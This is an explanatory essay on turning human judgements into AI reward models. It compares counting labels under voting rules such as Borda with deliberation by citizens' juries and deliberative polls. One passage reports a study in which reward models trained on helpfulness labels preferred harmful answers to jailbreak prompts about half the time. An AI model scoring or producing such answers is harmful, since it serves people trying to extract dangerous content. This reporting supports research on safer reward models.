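# Aggregating or Deliberating: How to Collect Human Preferences for AI Reward Models

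## How human judgements become a reward model, and what aggregating and deliberating mean

A reward model gives any response from an AI system a numerical score meant to reflect how good people would find it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train reward models on human judgements and then use the scores to adjust how the chatbot answers. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It depends on people comparing responses, and they often disagree about the same pair.

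Developers can handle the disagreement by collecting each person's judgement separately and combining the judgements under a rule, as an election combines ballots. They can also have people hear evidence and discuss it together before giving their final judgements, in the hope of leaving less disagreement to combine. Political theorists call the combining aggregation and the discussion deliberation, and they were debating how the two relate long before reward models existed.

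### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat. The developer has the model write two responses. Response y sets out the main arguments without taking a side, while response y′ says that eating meat is wrong and gives reasons. A labeller, often a paid contractor, reads both and picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the labeller's choice together make up a preference label.

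Labellers could instead score each response out of ten, but people use such scales inconsistently, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as a reason for asking which of two outputs is better. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts pairwise comparison among the simplest and most common forms of human feedback. To train InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so the team gathered comparisons quickly, on about 33,000 prompts.

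The next step turns labels into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that ties the chance of winning a comparison to a difference in scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

The left side is the probability that a person drawn at random from the population prefers y to y′ as an answer to this prompt. On the right, r(y) and r(y′) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If y scores 2 points higher, it is about 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no probability.

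The reward model's scores are of little use at the start of training. For each label, the developer's software computes a penalty, log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the response the labeller chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The penalty is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the chosen response's score falls below the other's. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of these penalties over all labels. Because the reward model is a language model that takes text as input, it can also score responses that no labeller saw.

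In the last step, the chatbot produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards responses with higher scores. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much from its starting version. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) still describes this sequence as the standard one.

### What one score does to a disagreement

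Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about meat, and 60 prefer y. If these are the only labels, the total penalty is smallest when σ(r(y) − r(y′)) equals 0.6. The gap between the scores is then the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The reward model might return 0.41 for y and 0 for y′, and these scores are the same for everyone, including the 40 people who preferred y′.

The gap still reflects some of the disagreement, since a split of 99 to 1 would have produced a gap of 4.6. But it is the same whether 60 people firmly want chatbots to stay neutral and 40 firmly want a straight answer, or all 100 are nearly indifferent and would each pick y six times out of ten. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the method treats labellers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable when people are picking the more accurate summary of a text, but it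 is a substantive assumption when the subject is the ethics of eating meat.

Later training can also widen a narrow split. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of the last step, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. If a chatbot at first gives y and y′ equally often, then with β at 1 it ends up giving y 60% of the time, which matches the split among the 100 people. With β at 10, it gives y 98% of the time. Many developers discard the split even earlier by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair, which records a 60 to 40 split the same way as a 99 to 1 split.

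Ouyang and colleagues' labellers had passed a screening test and worked from shared instructions. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the team considered quite high for so complex a task. Three years earlier, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent, and noted that many of the pairs were close. These results mix slips and near-ties with real differences of value. They also come mostly from everyday requests. Nearly half of OpenAI's prompts asked for a piece of writing, and few would have raised a moral controversy, so we can probably learn little from them about how far people diverge on a question like the one about meat. Ouyang and colleagues said that their models reflect the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and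 researchers, and not human values at large.

### Written principles and an AI grader

People can also write rules instead of judging responses. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles in ordinary language, called a constitution. A language model then receives a prompt, two responses and a principle, for example that a chatbot should not take sides on contested moral questions, and picks the response that fits the principle better. This pick serves as a preference label, and the rest of the training is unchanged. The model can use a short constitution to generate labels for any number of prompts.

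Under this arrangement the 100 people never compare y with y′. They may still disagree about whether a principle of neutrality belongs on the list, how to word it, and whether it should give way when it conflicts with a principle of answering directly. Halpern and colleagues remark that the problem of aggregation recurs at the level of principles, because a constitution is itself made by aggregating preferences over them, and somebody still has to use discretion where they conflict. The two camps dispute, among other things, whether that description also fits a group that agreed on a text through discussion.

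### Aggregation, deliberation and three ways to decide

In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, the philosopher Christian List (2017) gives definitions that suit both camps. He defines an aggregation rule as a function that takes the votes or preferences of a group's members and returns a collective decision or preference. Suppose three people vote x, x and y. Majority rule returns x, a rule that requires everyone's support selects neither option, and a dictatorship of the third person returns y. Because the dictatorship also counts as an aggregation rule, the term does not imply fairness.

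Fitting a reward model to many people's labels meets this definition, and under idealised conditions it ranks responses exactly as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would. But Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters usually face a fixed list of candidates and that theorists often assume each voter ranks all of them. Labellers each see only a small sample from an endless range of prompts and responses. Developers also want a way to score responses that do not yet exist, whereas an election only has to name a winner.

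List defines deliberation as a communicative procedure, usually held before a collective decision, that is designed to promote substantive, balanced and civil discussion. Substantive discussion deals with the options and the reasons for and against them, which can include personal stories. Balanced discussion gives different views and arguments a hearing, and civil discussion requires people to treat one another with respect. Other theorists ask for more, such as talk entirely free of power or aimed only at the common good. List chooses a definition that real meetings can satisfy. It does not require agreement, so whether a discussion ends in consensus is an empirical question.

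With these terms he distinguishes three models of collective decision-making.

| Model | Steps | The 100 people and the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure aggregative | Individual opinions, then a voting rule | Each person labels the pair alone, and a rule combines the labels |
| Pure deliberative | Individual opinions, then discussion that itself yields the decision | They talk until they reach a consensus or a compromise, and nobody votes |
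| Mixed | Individual opinions, then discussion, then a voting rule | They talk, label the pair afterwards, and a rule combines the later labels |

Standard RLHF follows the pure aggregative model. It combines labellers' opinions as they stand and does not require labellers to hear one another's reasons.

### Citizens' juries and deliberative polls

Most organised deliberation among ordinary citizens takes place in mini-publics, groups chosen by lot to resemble a larger population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps: selecting members, learning, deliberating and delivering an outcome. Citizens' juries and deliberative polls share the early steps but differ in the outcome they deliver.

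Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971. His Jefferson Center recommends 15 to 24 jurors and three to six days, while guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency describes juries of about 8 to 12. Juries elsewhere tend to be larger. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a 2020 OECD chapter, Česnulaitytė found an average of 34 people and about four days of meetings, typically over five weeks. In Canada and Australia, organisers often post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random, then hold a second draw among those who accept to match the group to the population on traits such as age and gender.

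Jurors then hear from experts and advocates and question them. In *What is a Citizens’ Jury?*, the Australian organiser newDemocracy says it asks jurors what they need to know and whom they would trust to tell them, and uses the answers to choose speakers. It considers 40 hours in person a minimum. Trained facilitators run the discussions and try to keep confident speakers from dominating.

A citizens' jury ends with joint recommendations, which the jurors write in their own words in the Jefferson Center's design. Organisers differ on how a jury should agree on them. newDemocracy advises an 80% threshold for a final decision, but says of its own projects that juries rarely need a vote and are often unanimous, with any minority view going into the report. Citizens' assemblies, which are similar to juries but larger and longer, vote on their final recommendations, most commonly by majority,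 according to Česnulaitytė. The margins can be wide. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of mini-publics in which three quarters of the proposed policies had more than 90% agreement.

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. As Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains, organisers first survey a random sample of the population, then send the participants balanced briefing materials and invite them to meet for a weekend. In small groups with trained moderators, participants discuss the issue and prepare questions, which they put to experts and politicians who disagree. At the end they answer the original survey again. On average, the polls in Česnulaitytė's data had 226 participants, far more than a jury, and lasted 1.6 days.

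A deliberative poll produces a set of individual answers from before and after the discussion. In a 2011 poll on Korean unification, the share of South Korean participants who favoured continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. Participants who still disagreed said so on the questionnaire and did not have to accept a common text or try to block one. The percentages do not by themselves settle what anyone should do, but a government can decide to act on them. In 2017 South Korea's government asked 471 citizens, in a three-day deliberative poll, whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The participants recommended resuming construction, and the government followed their recommendation.

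The two outputs could be used at different points in training a chatbot. A jury's recommendations are prose, so they could serve as principles for an AI grader. A deliberative poll could ask its participants to compare pairs of responses, and its second survey would then collect their preference labels after they had talked with each other. Forums on AI behaviour have already met, some in collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI.

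Suppose the 100 people discuss the two answers about meat before judging them. If they all came to favour y, majority rule, an 80% threshold and the Bradley–Terry model would all rank y first, so the choice among these rules would not affect the ranking. If the split instead moved from 60–40 to 75–25, the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores would grow from 0.41 to 1.10, but that gap would still come from an aggregation rule, and 25 people would still prefer the other answer. Can discussion remove the need for a rule, or does it only change what goes into one? The answer depends partly on evidence about how often, and how far, discussion brings people together. It also depends on a conceptual question with no obvious answer, which is whether a group that agrees without voting has used no rule or has used one that requires everyone's consent.

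## The case for counting separate judgements under a stated rule

A developer who fits one reward model to people who disagree is combining their judgements, even if nobody on the team chose a rule for doing so. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from this fact in their case for counting, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They describe the way ordinary RLHF combines judgements as opaque or flawed, and urge developers to draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They expect a deliberately chosen rule to take in more people's wishes, give more reliable answers on questions of fact and win wider acceptance.

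Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, extend the argument beyond labels to decisions about whether to build a system at all, which data to train it on and what to optimise. The preferences of the people affected usually enter these decisions implicitly or not at all. Bachmann and colleagues think democratic control involves more than counting, and they expect many people to need some deliberation to form a preference before a rule can combine it with others, because few of those affected are machine-learning experts.

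### One set of rankings, three winners

The choice of rule matters because sensible rules can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues show this with an example of 23 people who each rank three options, which could be three chatbot responses, A, B and C.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

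The Borda count gives a response two points for each person who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it last. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins.

Instant runoff, which several countries use in elections, eliminates the option with the fewest first places. C has six, against nine for B and eight for A, so C is eliminated. Four of C's six supporters rank A next and two rank B, so A beats B by 12 to 11.

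Ranked pairs, a third rule, starts by comparing options two at a time. Suppose a majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10), and C to A (15 to 8). Each of the 23 people has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a majority cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and the other two rank B first, C second and A last.

Each response therefore wins under one of the rules, although nobody has changed their mind. If a developer reports that the 23 people prefer C, that result depends on the Borda count as well as on their preferences.

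### The rule inside standard training

Ordinary reward modelling, under idealised conditions, picks C. To see why, take one prompt and a finite set of candidate responses. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate, which ranks responses in the same order as the points did. (C's 25 points are the 25 comparisons it wins out of 46.) Suppose the developer knows the true share of people on each side of every pair, gives every pair equal weight, and can assign each response any score at all. The theorem is that the scores with the lowest total Bradley–Terry penalty rank the responses exactly by Borda score:

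r(y) > r(z) if and only if Borda(y) > Borda(z)

The proof is short. Let P be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let σ(r(y) − r(z)) be the share that the model predicts. Raising y's score a little lowers the penalty on labels that favour y and raises it on labels that favour z. The net rate of change is the predicted share minus the true share, σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P. At the minimum, these terms must cancel when summed over everything y competes against, which gives

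average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z) = Borda(y)

The model's predicted win rate for y thus equals y's real win rate. Let f(t) be the predicted win rate of a response with score t, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. Since σ is increasing, so is f. Every response y satisfies f(r(y)) = Borda(y), so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher r.

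When A's score is fixed at 0, the fit for the 23 people gives B a score of about 0.23 and C about 0.29. Further training on these scores would push a chatbot hardest towards C, even though 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF. The result is a large part of the case for counting, because it shows that the standard method is itself a voting rule with known faults.

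Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which changes the rule even though it looks like routine cleaning of noisy labels. Every share in the equation becomes 1 or 0, so a response's win rate depends only on how many majority contests it wins. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule. In the example, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie and C loses its lead.

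Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured what can happen when developers combine labels without examining how. They trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which response is more helpful and half record which is more harmless. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, and one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%. A model trained on both sets did so for 25.1%, a compromise nobody had chosen. The team then had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of the range, which penalises a response when the labels conflict. This cut the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2%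 to 66.2%. The conflict came from different labelling instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be when people disagree about values.

### What the Borda count rewards

In the example, C has the fewest first places, with six, but also the fewest last places, with four against eight for B and 11 for A. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broad acceptability over depth of support and marks down responses that polarise people. That seems a reasonable way to choose a chatbot's answer to a moral question when millions of people will receive it. The classic criticism is that Borda also favours bland responses over distinctive ones, which would be a worse fault in a reward model for poetry.

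Borda also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If 80 students each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 each gain ten, mentioning it raises the average by 1.2 units but loses the comparison 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, so another rule would not fix this. The developer would have to ask people how much the difference matters to them. That would give more weight to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous in other settings.

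A different problem is that adding a near-duplicate answer can change the winner under Borda. In the earlier example, 100 people split 60 to 40 between y, the neutral answer about eating meat, and y′. The developer now adds y″, a clumsier paraphrase of y′ that everybody likes slightly less than y′. The 60 rank y first, then y′, then y″. The other 40 rank y′ first, then y″, then y. Borda gives y 120 points and y′ 140, so y′ now wins even though 60 people still prefer y to both y′ and y″.

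Elections rarely have near-identical candidates, but language models often produce near-identical responses, because their responses cluster around a few ways of answering a prompt. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard reward fitting is sensitive to such copies. To demonstrate this, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of labeller who attached different importance to food, art and romance. The reward model scored descriptions about romance highest at first. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, it scored descriptions about art highest.

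Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight that one would have had alone. With these weights, the scores for the three topics hardly changed when the copies were added. Someone has to choose the numerical measure of text similarity that the method needs. Procaccia and colleagues add that a single constructed case cannot show how often copies distort real training data.

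### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet three conditions unless it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person's preferences always prevail. First, the rule must accept any combination of individual rankings and always return a complete, consistent collective ranking. Second, if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must rank the preferred option higher. Third, the collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

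All three rules in the example break the independence demand. Borda ranks C above B when A is present, but without A the same people put B above C by 13 to 10. Removing B moves C above A under instant runoff, and removing C moves A above B under ranked pairs. For a reward model, the order of two responses can therefore depend on which others the developer happened to sample.

Some rules can still be better than others under the theorem, and Dai and Fleisig call it naive to conclude that public input is hopeless. They argue that the properties a rule should have depend on the decision at hand. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a non-dictatorial rule for rankings will generally have to relax independence, as many respectable rules do.

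Developers can also stop requiring a single ranking. A reward model's scores always put responses in order, so they can't match all three majorities in a cycle. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative called the maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability, making a mixture that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head votes. For the 23 people, it would give B with probability 7/11, A with probability 3/11 and C with probability 1/11. Against A, for instance, the mixture offers C one time in 11, which wins by seven votes, and B seven times in 11, which loses by one, so it breaks even overall. A chatbot using this mixture would give C, the Borda winner, least often. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot towards such a mixture directly, without first scoring each response.

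### Putting the rule between the rankings and the reward model

Conitzer and colleagues start from a version of RLHF in which one evaluator ranks several responses to a prompt and the ranking goes straight into the training data. They propose instead that several people rank the same responses separately and that a stated rule combine their rankings into one collective ranking. Only the collective ranking trains the reward model. They call this reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. Each prompt then has a single ranking, so the Bradley–Terry fit no longer settles disagreements between people about that prompt. A developer working with the 23 people would have to decide which of A, B and C the training data puts first, and could be asked to justify the choice.

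The extra step takes more labour, since 23 people now do what one did before. A second version of the proposal needs fewer rankings. The developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, generates a sample of characteristics that matches the affected population, and combines the predicted ratings under a stated rule. This can also correct for an unrepresentative panel, for example one much younger than the public. But most of the ratings then come from simulated people, so the result can be no better than the predictions.

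Neither version settles which rule to state. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller's view that the Borda count often works well but that majority rule might be better for key normative decisions. If so, a developer could reasonably use one rule to choose the best way to explain a mathematics problem and another to decide how to discuss a conspiracy theory.

### When people misreport

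Counting relies on people's reports matching their real preferences. Advocates of discussion doubt that quick labels express real preferences, and even people with firm preferences may have reason to misstate them. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a response out of ten, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The mean is 5. The first person thinks that is too high and reports 0, which lowers the mean to 4. The median is 6 whether the first person reports 3 or 0. With the median, nobody who only wants the group's rating to be close to their own can gain by lying. This works because the median doesn't depend on how strongly the first person objects, so it would still be 6 if their honest rating were 0.

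Rules based on rankings cannot prevent dishonest voting so easily. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that under every reasonable voting rule, a dishonest ballot sometimes helps the voter who casts it. Under Borda, two of the nine people who rank B first, C second and A third could rank C last instead. C would then drop from 25 points to 23, and B would win with 24.

Researchers disagree about how much strategic misreporting matters for reward models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examined two methods designed for labellers with diverse preferences and found that labellers can gain by misreporting under both. Under one of them, a single strategic labeller can ruin the result in the worst case. Dai and Fleisig think the problem is less pressing when there are very many possible responses and the output is a scoring function instead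 of a winner. They cite work on a simpler task, sorting items into two classes, where about 10% of the evaluators had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. These views are compatible, because the first concerns the worst case and the second a typical one. Contractors who label scattered pairs for pay have little reason to coordinate, but campaigners would have good reason to if a developer announced a public vote on how its chatbot discusses abortion.

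### Does voting theory fit reward models?

The differences Dai and Fleisig point out between elections and labelling raise a more basic difficulty, since a reward model has to score responses and serve people that never appeared in the data. They divide the problem into generalising from seen responses to unseen ones and combining the views of people who disagree. They say research on RLHF has dealt almost exclusively with generalising. A theorem about combining views may fail once the model also has to generalise.

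Part of the trouble is that one comparison per labeller cannot separate indifference from firm disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of labeller there are and in what proportions. If those assumptions hold, adding one comparison per person would let a developer apply almost any rule for weighing gains and losses across people.

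Dai and Fleisig would keep the theory and rewrite its requirements. Their version of unanimity covers responses and people outside the training data. It requires that if everyone in the population would score one response higher than another by more than some margin, the reward model does so too. They expect other requirements, such as a ban on ties, to have no clear use here.

It is hard to guarantee that a reward model will respect even a unanimous preference. The Borda theorem allows each response to be scored independently, whereas a real reward model computes all scores from shared parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues proved that in the simplest such model, where the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, the best fit can rank one response above another that every labeller prefers.

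*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen with only one labeller. If we call the two features accuracy and warmth, the labeller cares mostly about warmth. The labeller prefers response a to b because a is far more accurate and just as warm, and prefers c to b because c is slightly warmer, though slightly less accurate. If the total size of the weights is capped, the fit reduces the penalty most by separating a from b and c, which differ from it mainly in accuracy, so it puts almost all the weight on accuracy. Response c then scores below b, despite the labeller's preference, because it is slightly less accurate. With several labellers no explicit cap is necessary, because large weights increase the penalty wherever people disagree.

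A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of fixed size. They also prove that unanimity holds for weighted sums in an idealised setting where the comparisons point evenly in all directions and the responses in each pair are equally far apart, although the scores can still contradict a consistent set of majorities. They suggest that developers consider this result when choosing which pairs to show people. All of these failures come from constructed cases with fixed features, whereas large reward models often learn their features during training, so we can't infer from the proofs how often deployed systems fail this way.

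In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) take the features and comparisons as given. They add a correction to each response's weighted sum, and compute the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference. When majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it, but never drop a unanimous preference. The corrected scores then meet both requirements for any set of labels.

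The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer scoring new responses must use the weighted sum alone. Nasipuri and colleagues devised a second method that also penalises the weighted sum for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a real dataset that records each labeller's choices separately, the method reduced these violations by about 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit of the same form. Most violations remained, so a developer who announces a rule would still have to check whether the trained model follows it.

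## The case for discussing until people agree

Voting rules take people's judgements as given. Some political theorists object that these judgements are often hasty or selfish, and that people who reasoned together properly would not need a vote. In a much-quoted statement of this view, Jon Elster (1986) wrote in *The Market and the Forum* that there would "not be any need for an aggregating mechanism", since rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous.

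Elster was summarising this view, in what he called a somewhat stylised form, from the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). Writers sometimes attribute it to Elster himself, as Perote-Peña and Piggins (2012) do in *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*. Elster largely sympathised with the theory, but he concluded that discussion could only supplement voting, because time runs out before everyone agrees.

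### Agreement through reasons

Elster rebuilt the theory from two premises. The first is that nobody in a public debate can defend an option just by saying it benefits them. Suppose one of the 100 people judging the two answers about eating meat is a cattle farmer. The farmer can't argue that a chatbot should stay neutral because criticism of meat hurts sales. They have to offer a reason that others might share, such as that users should make up their own minds.

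The second premise is that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it. Elster regarded this as a psychological claim that still needs explaining. If the farmer's views shift only because saying one thing and wanting another is uncomfortable, the farmer has not been persuaded by reasons. Elster also doubted that public debate filters out self-interest, since the farmer may sincerely adopt whichever theory of the common good favours cattle farming.

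In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) proposes the discourse principle, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as participants in a discussion of reasons. Each person must be free to say no, and those who say yes must do so only because the "unforced force of the better argument" has convinced them that the norm is right. If the 60 supporters of the neutral answer won over the other 40 by promising to back them on another question, all 100 would consent, and a rule requiring unanimity would select the neutral answer. Habermas would call that a contract, which does not meet his standard.

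Habermas also gives agreement a larger role for norms than for facts. If engineers agree after careful discussion that a bridge is safe, their agreement is evidence, but the bridge may still fall. He thinks agreement on a norm helps make the norm valid, although people can discover later that they reasoned badly. On this view, a majority vote gives a norm much weaker support because it doesn't show that the people who lost could accept the result.

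Habermas thinks that people in a pluralistic society won't agree on what makes a life good, because they hold competing conceptions of it, but that they can still look for norms that are equally in everyone's interest. So the 100 people might never agree on whether eating meat is wrong, but they could still agree on how a chatbot should answer a stranger who asks about it.

Many philosophers doubt the theory of language behind this case, Habermas's claim that the built-in purpose of speech is to reach understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, critics worry that he conflates understanding what someone says with agreeing with it. In *With Habermas against Habermas*, Jezierska argues that deliberation should aim at understanding rather than consensus, with agreement and disagreement as equally acceptable outcomes.

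### What discussion might add

One argument for discussing instead of voting is that people often have no settled preferences to count. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that preferences depend on the setting in which people decide. Elster recalls the fable of the fox who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them. Similarly, someone who has only used evasive chatbots might come to prefer evasive answers. Perote-Peña and Piggins list three ways discussion can improve such judgements: it can bring out new information, expose inconsistencies, and let people persuade one another that they were mistaken.

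However, discussion can also shape preferences badly. Elster worried that people would drift towards whatever the majority seemed to think. A secret ballot lets them vote against the majority, but it doesn't help if pressure to conform has already changed their minds. He said he would tend to trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it was unanimous.

Elster's title refers to a second argument, that people should settle public questions by giving reasons rather than by counting preferences. A shopper who picks a brand of coffee mainly affects themselves and doesn't have to explain the choice. A citizen chooses for other people too, and they can object if the choice rests on spite or prejudice. Labellers privately pick the response they like better, much as shoppers do, but the resulting reward model affects what millions of people read. A count of 60 to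 40 gives the minority no reason to accept the neutral answer. It also gives the same weight to a labeller who picked that answer for its arguments and one who picked it because it was shorter.

Perote-Peña and Piggins built a mathematical model in which one option is correct and people revise their judgements through debate. They found that even unanimity after the debate does not guarantee the correct choice. They do suggest that unanimity reached through persuasion has a different standing from unanimity that existed before anyone spoke.

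A group that talks can also come up with an option it wasn't given. Revel and Pénigaud point out that ordinary polls and deliberative polls both ask people to choose from a fixed list, whereas most policy problems are open-ended. Someone discussing the two answers about meat might propose a third, in which the chatbot sets out the arguments and then offers to say which it finds strongest. Both sides might prefer this to the answer they first chose, but no voting rule could have selected it from the original pair. People can also add options without meeting, as they do on Pol.is, an online platform where participants write statements and vote on one another's.

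The last argument is that taking part in structured discussion may make people more willing to accept outcomes they did not initially prefer. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) cite research suggesting this in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, and add that citizens accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the process was fair and inclusive. For a chatbot, nearly everyone affected by the decision will have been absent from the discussion, so they would need to trust a process they only heard about. People can also accept an outcome without changing their minds, so this is a weaker result than consensus.

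Three of these arguments support discussion before a vote just as well as discussion instead of one, because people can form better preferences, think of a new option and come to accept a decision, and still vote at the end. Only the argument that reasons should decide the outcome supports not voting at all, and it depends on the reasons being good enough to persuade everyone.

### Labels that may not record preferences

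Some evidence from AI training data now supports the doubt that people have ready-made preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether labels record preferences at all before asking how to combine them. The worry comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political questions months apart.

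Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion to report. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like task errors, and only one looked like a genuine view that had not yet settled.

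In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so their inconsistencies did not cancel out.

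Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so we can't infer that over half of all labels are non-attitudes. About 20% of the similar pairs they examined in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart. Both datasets use numerical ratings, and the researchers accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract survey question. They also think people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They don't know whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

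They propose repeating questions, improving instructions and giving unreliable answers less weight, but they don't propose citizens' juries. Their findings support discussion only if talking a question through gives people steadier views, which their experiments did not test. That seems plausible for the neutral answer about Kanye West, where a person might decide once and for all whether neutrality is a virtue in a chatbot, but discussion seems much less useful for "Hello".

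### Norms that people could agree on

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the sum of everyone's preferences would be the right target, even if developers could measure those preferences perfectly. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may hold values that they can't trade off on a single scale. Combined preferences may also not reflect what is good for people or what they would find acceptable.

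Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers confuse what people prefer overall with what they judge appropriate under a particular norm. A vegetarian might like a response because it says that eating meat is wrong, and still think that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't tell strangers so. If the instructions only ask for the better response, she could reasonably pick either one, and developers couldn't tell from her label whether she chose the response she prefers or the one she thinks is appropriate for the assistant.

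Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms that suit its social role, which all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant might then stay neutral about meat, while a chatbot run by a vegetarian charity would not have to. People with very different values could accept both arrangements, because they would only have to agree on how each system should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a research agenda and say they don't aim to argue decisively for any one thesis. The negotiation they describe also seems to allow agreements that each side accepts for its own benefit, which Habermas would count as contracts.

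In *A Matter of Principle*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) reach a similar conclusion by appealing to fairness. They criticise two popular targets for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give too little guidance to systems that work in many domains and affect many parties, and that both rest on the wrong kind of justification. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of fair processes, since these can meet a standard of public justification and vary with context. But a fair process could include a vote, so their account supports choosing principles together more clearly than it supports consensus.

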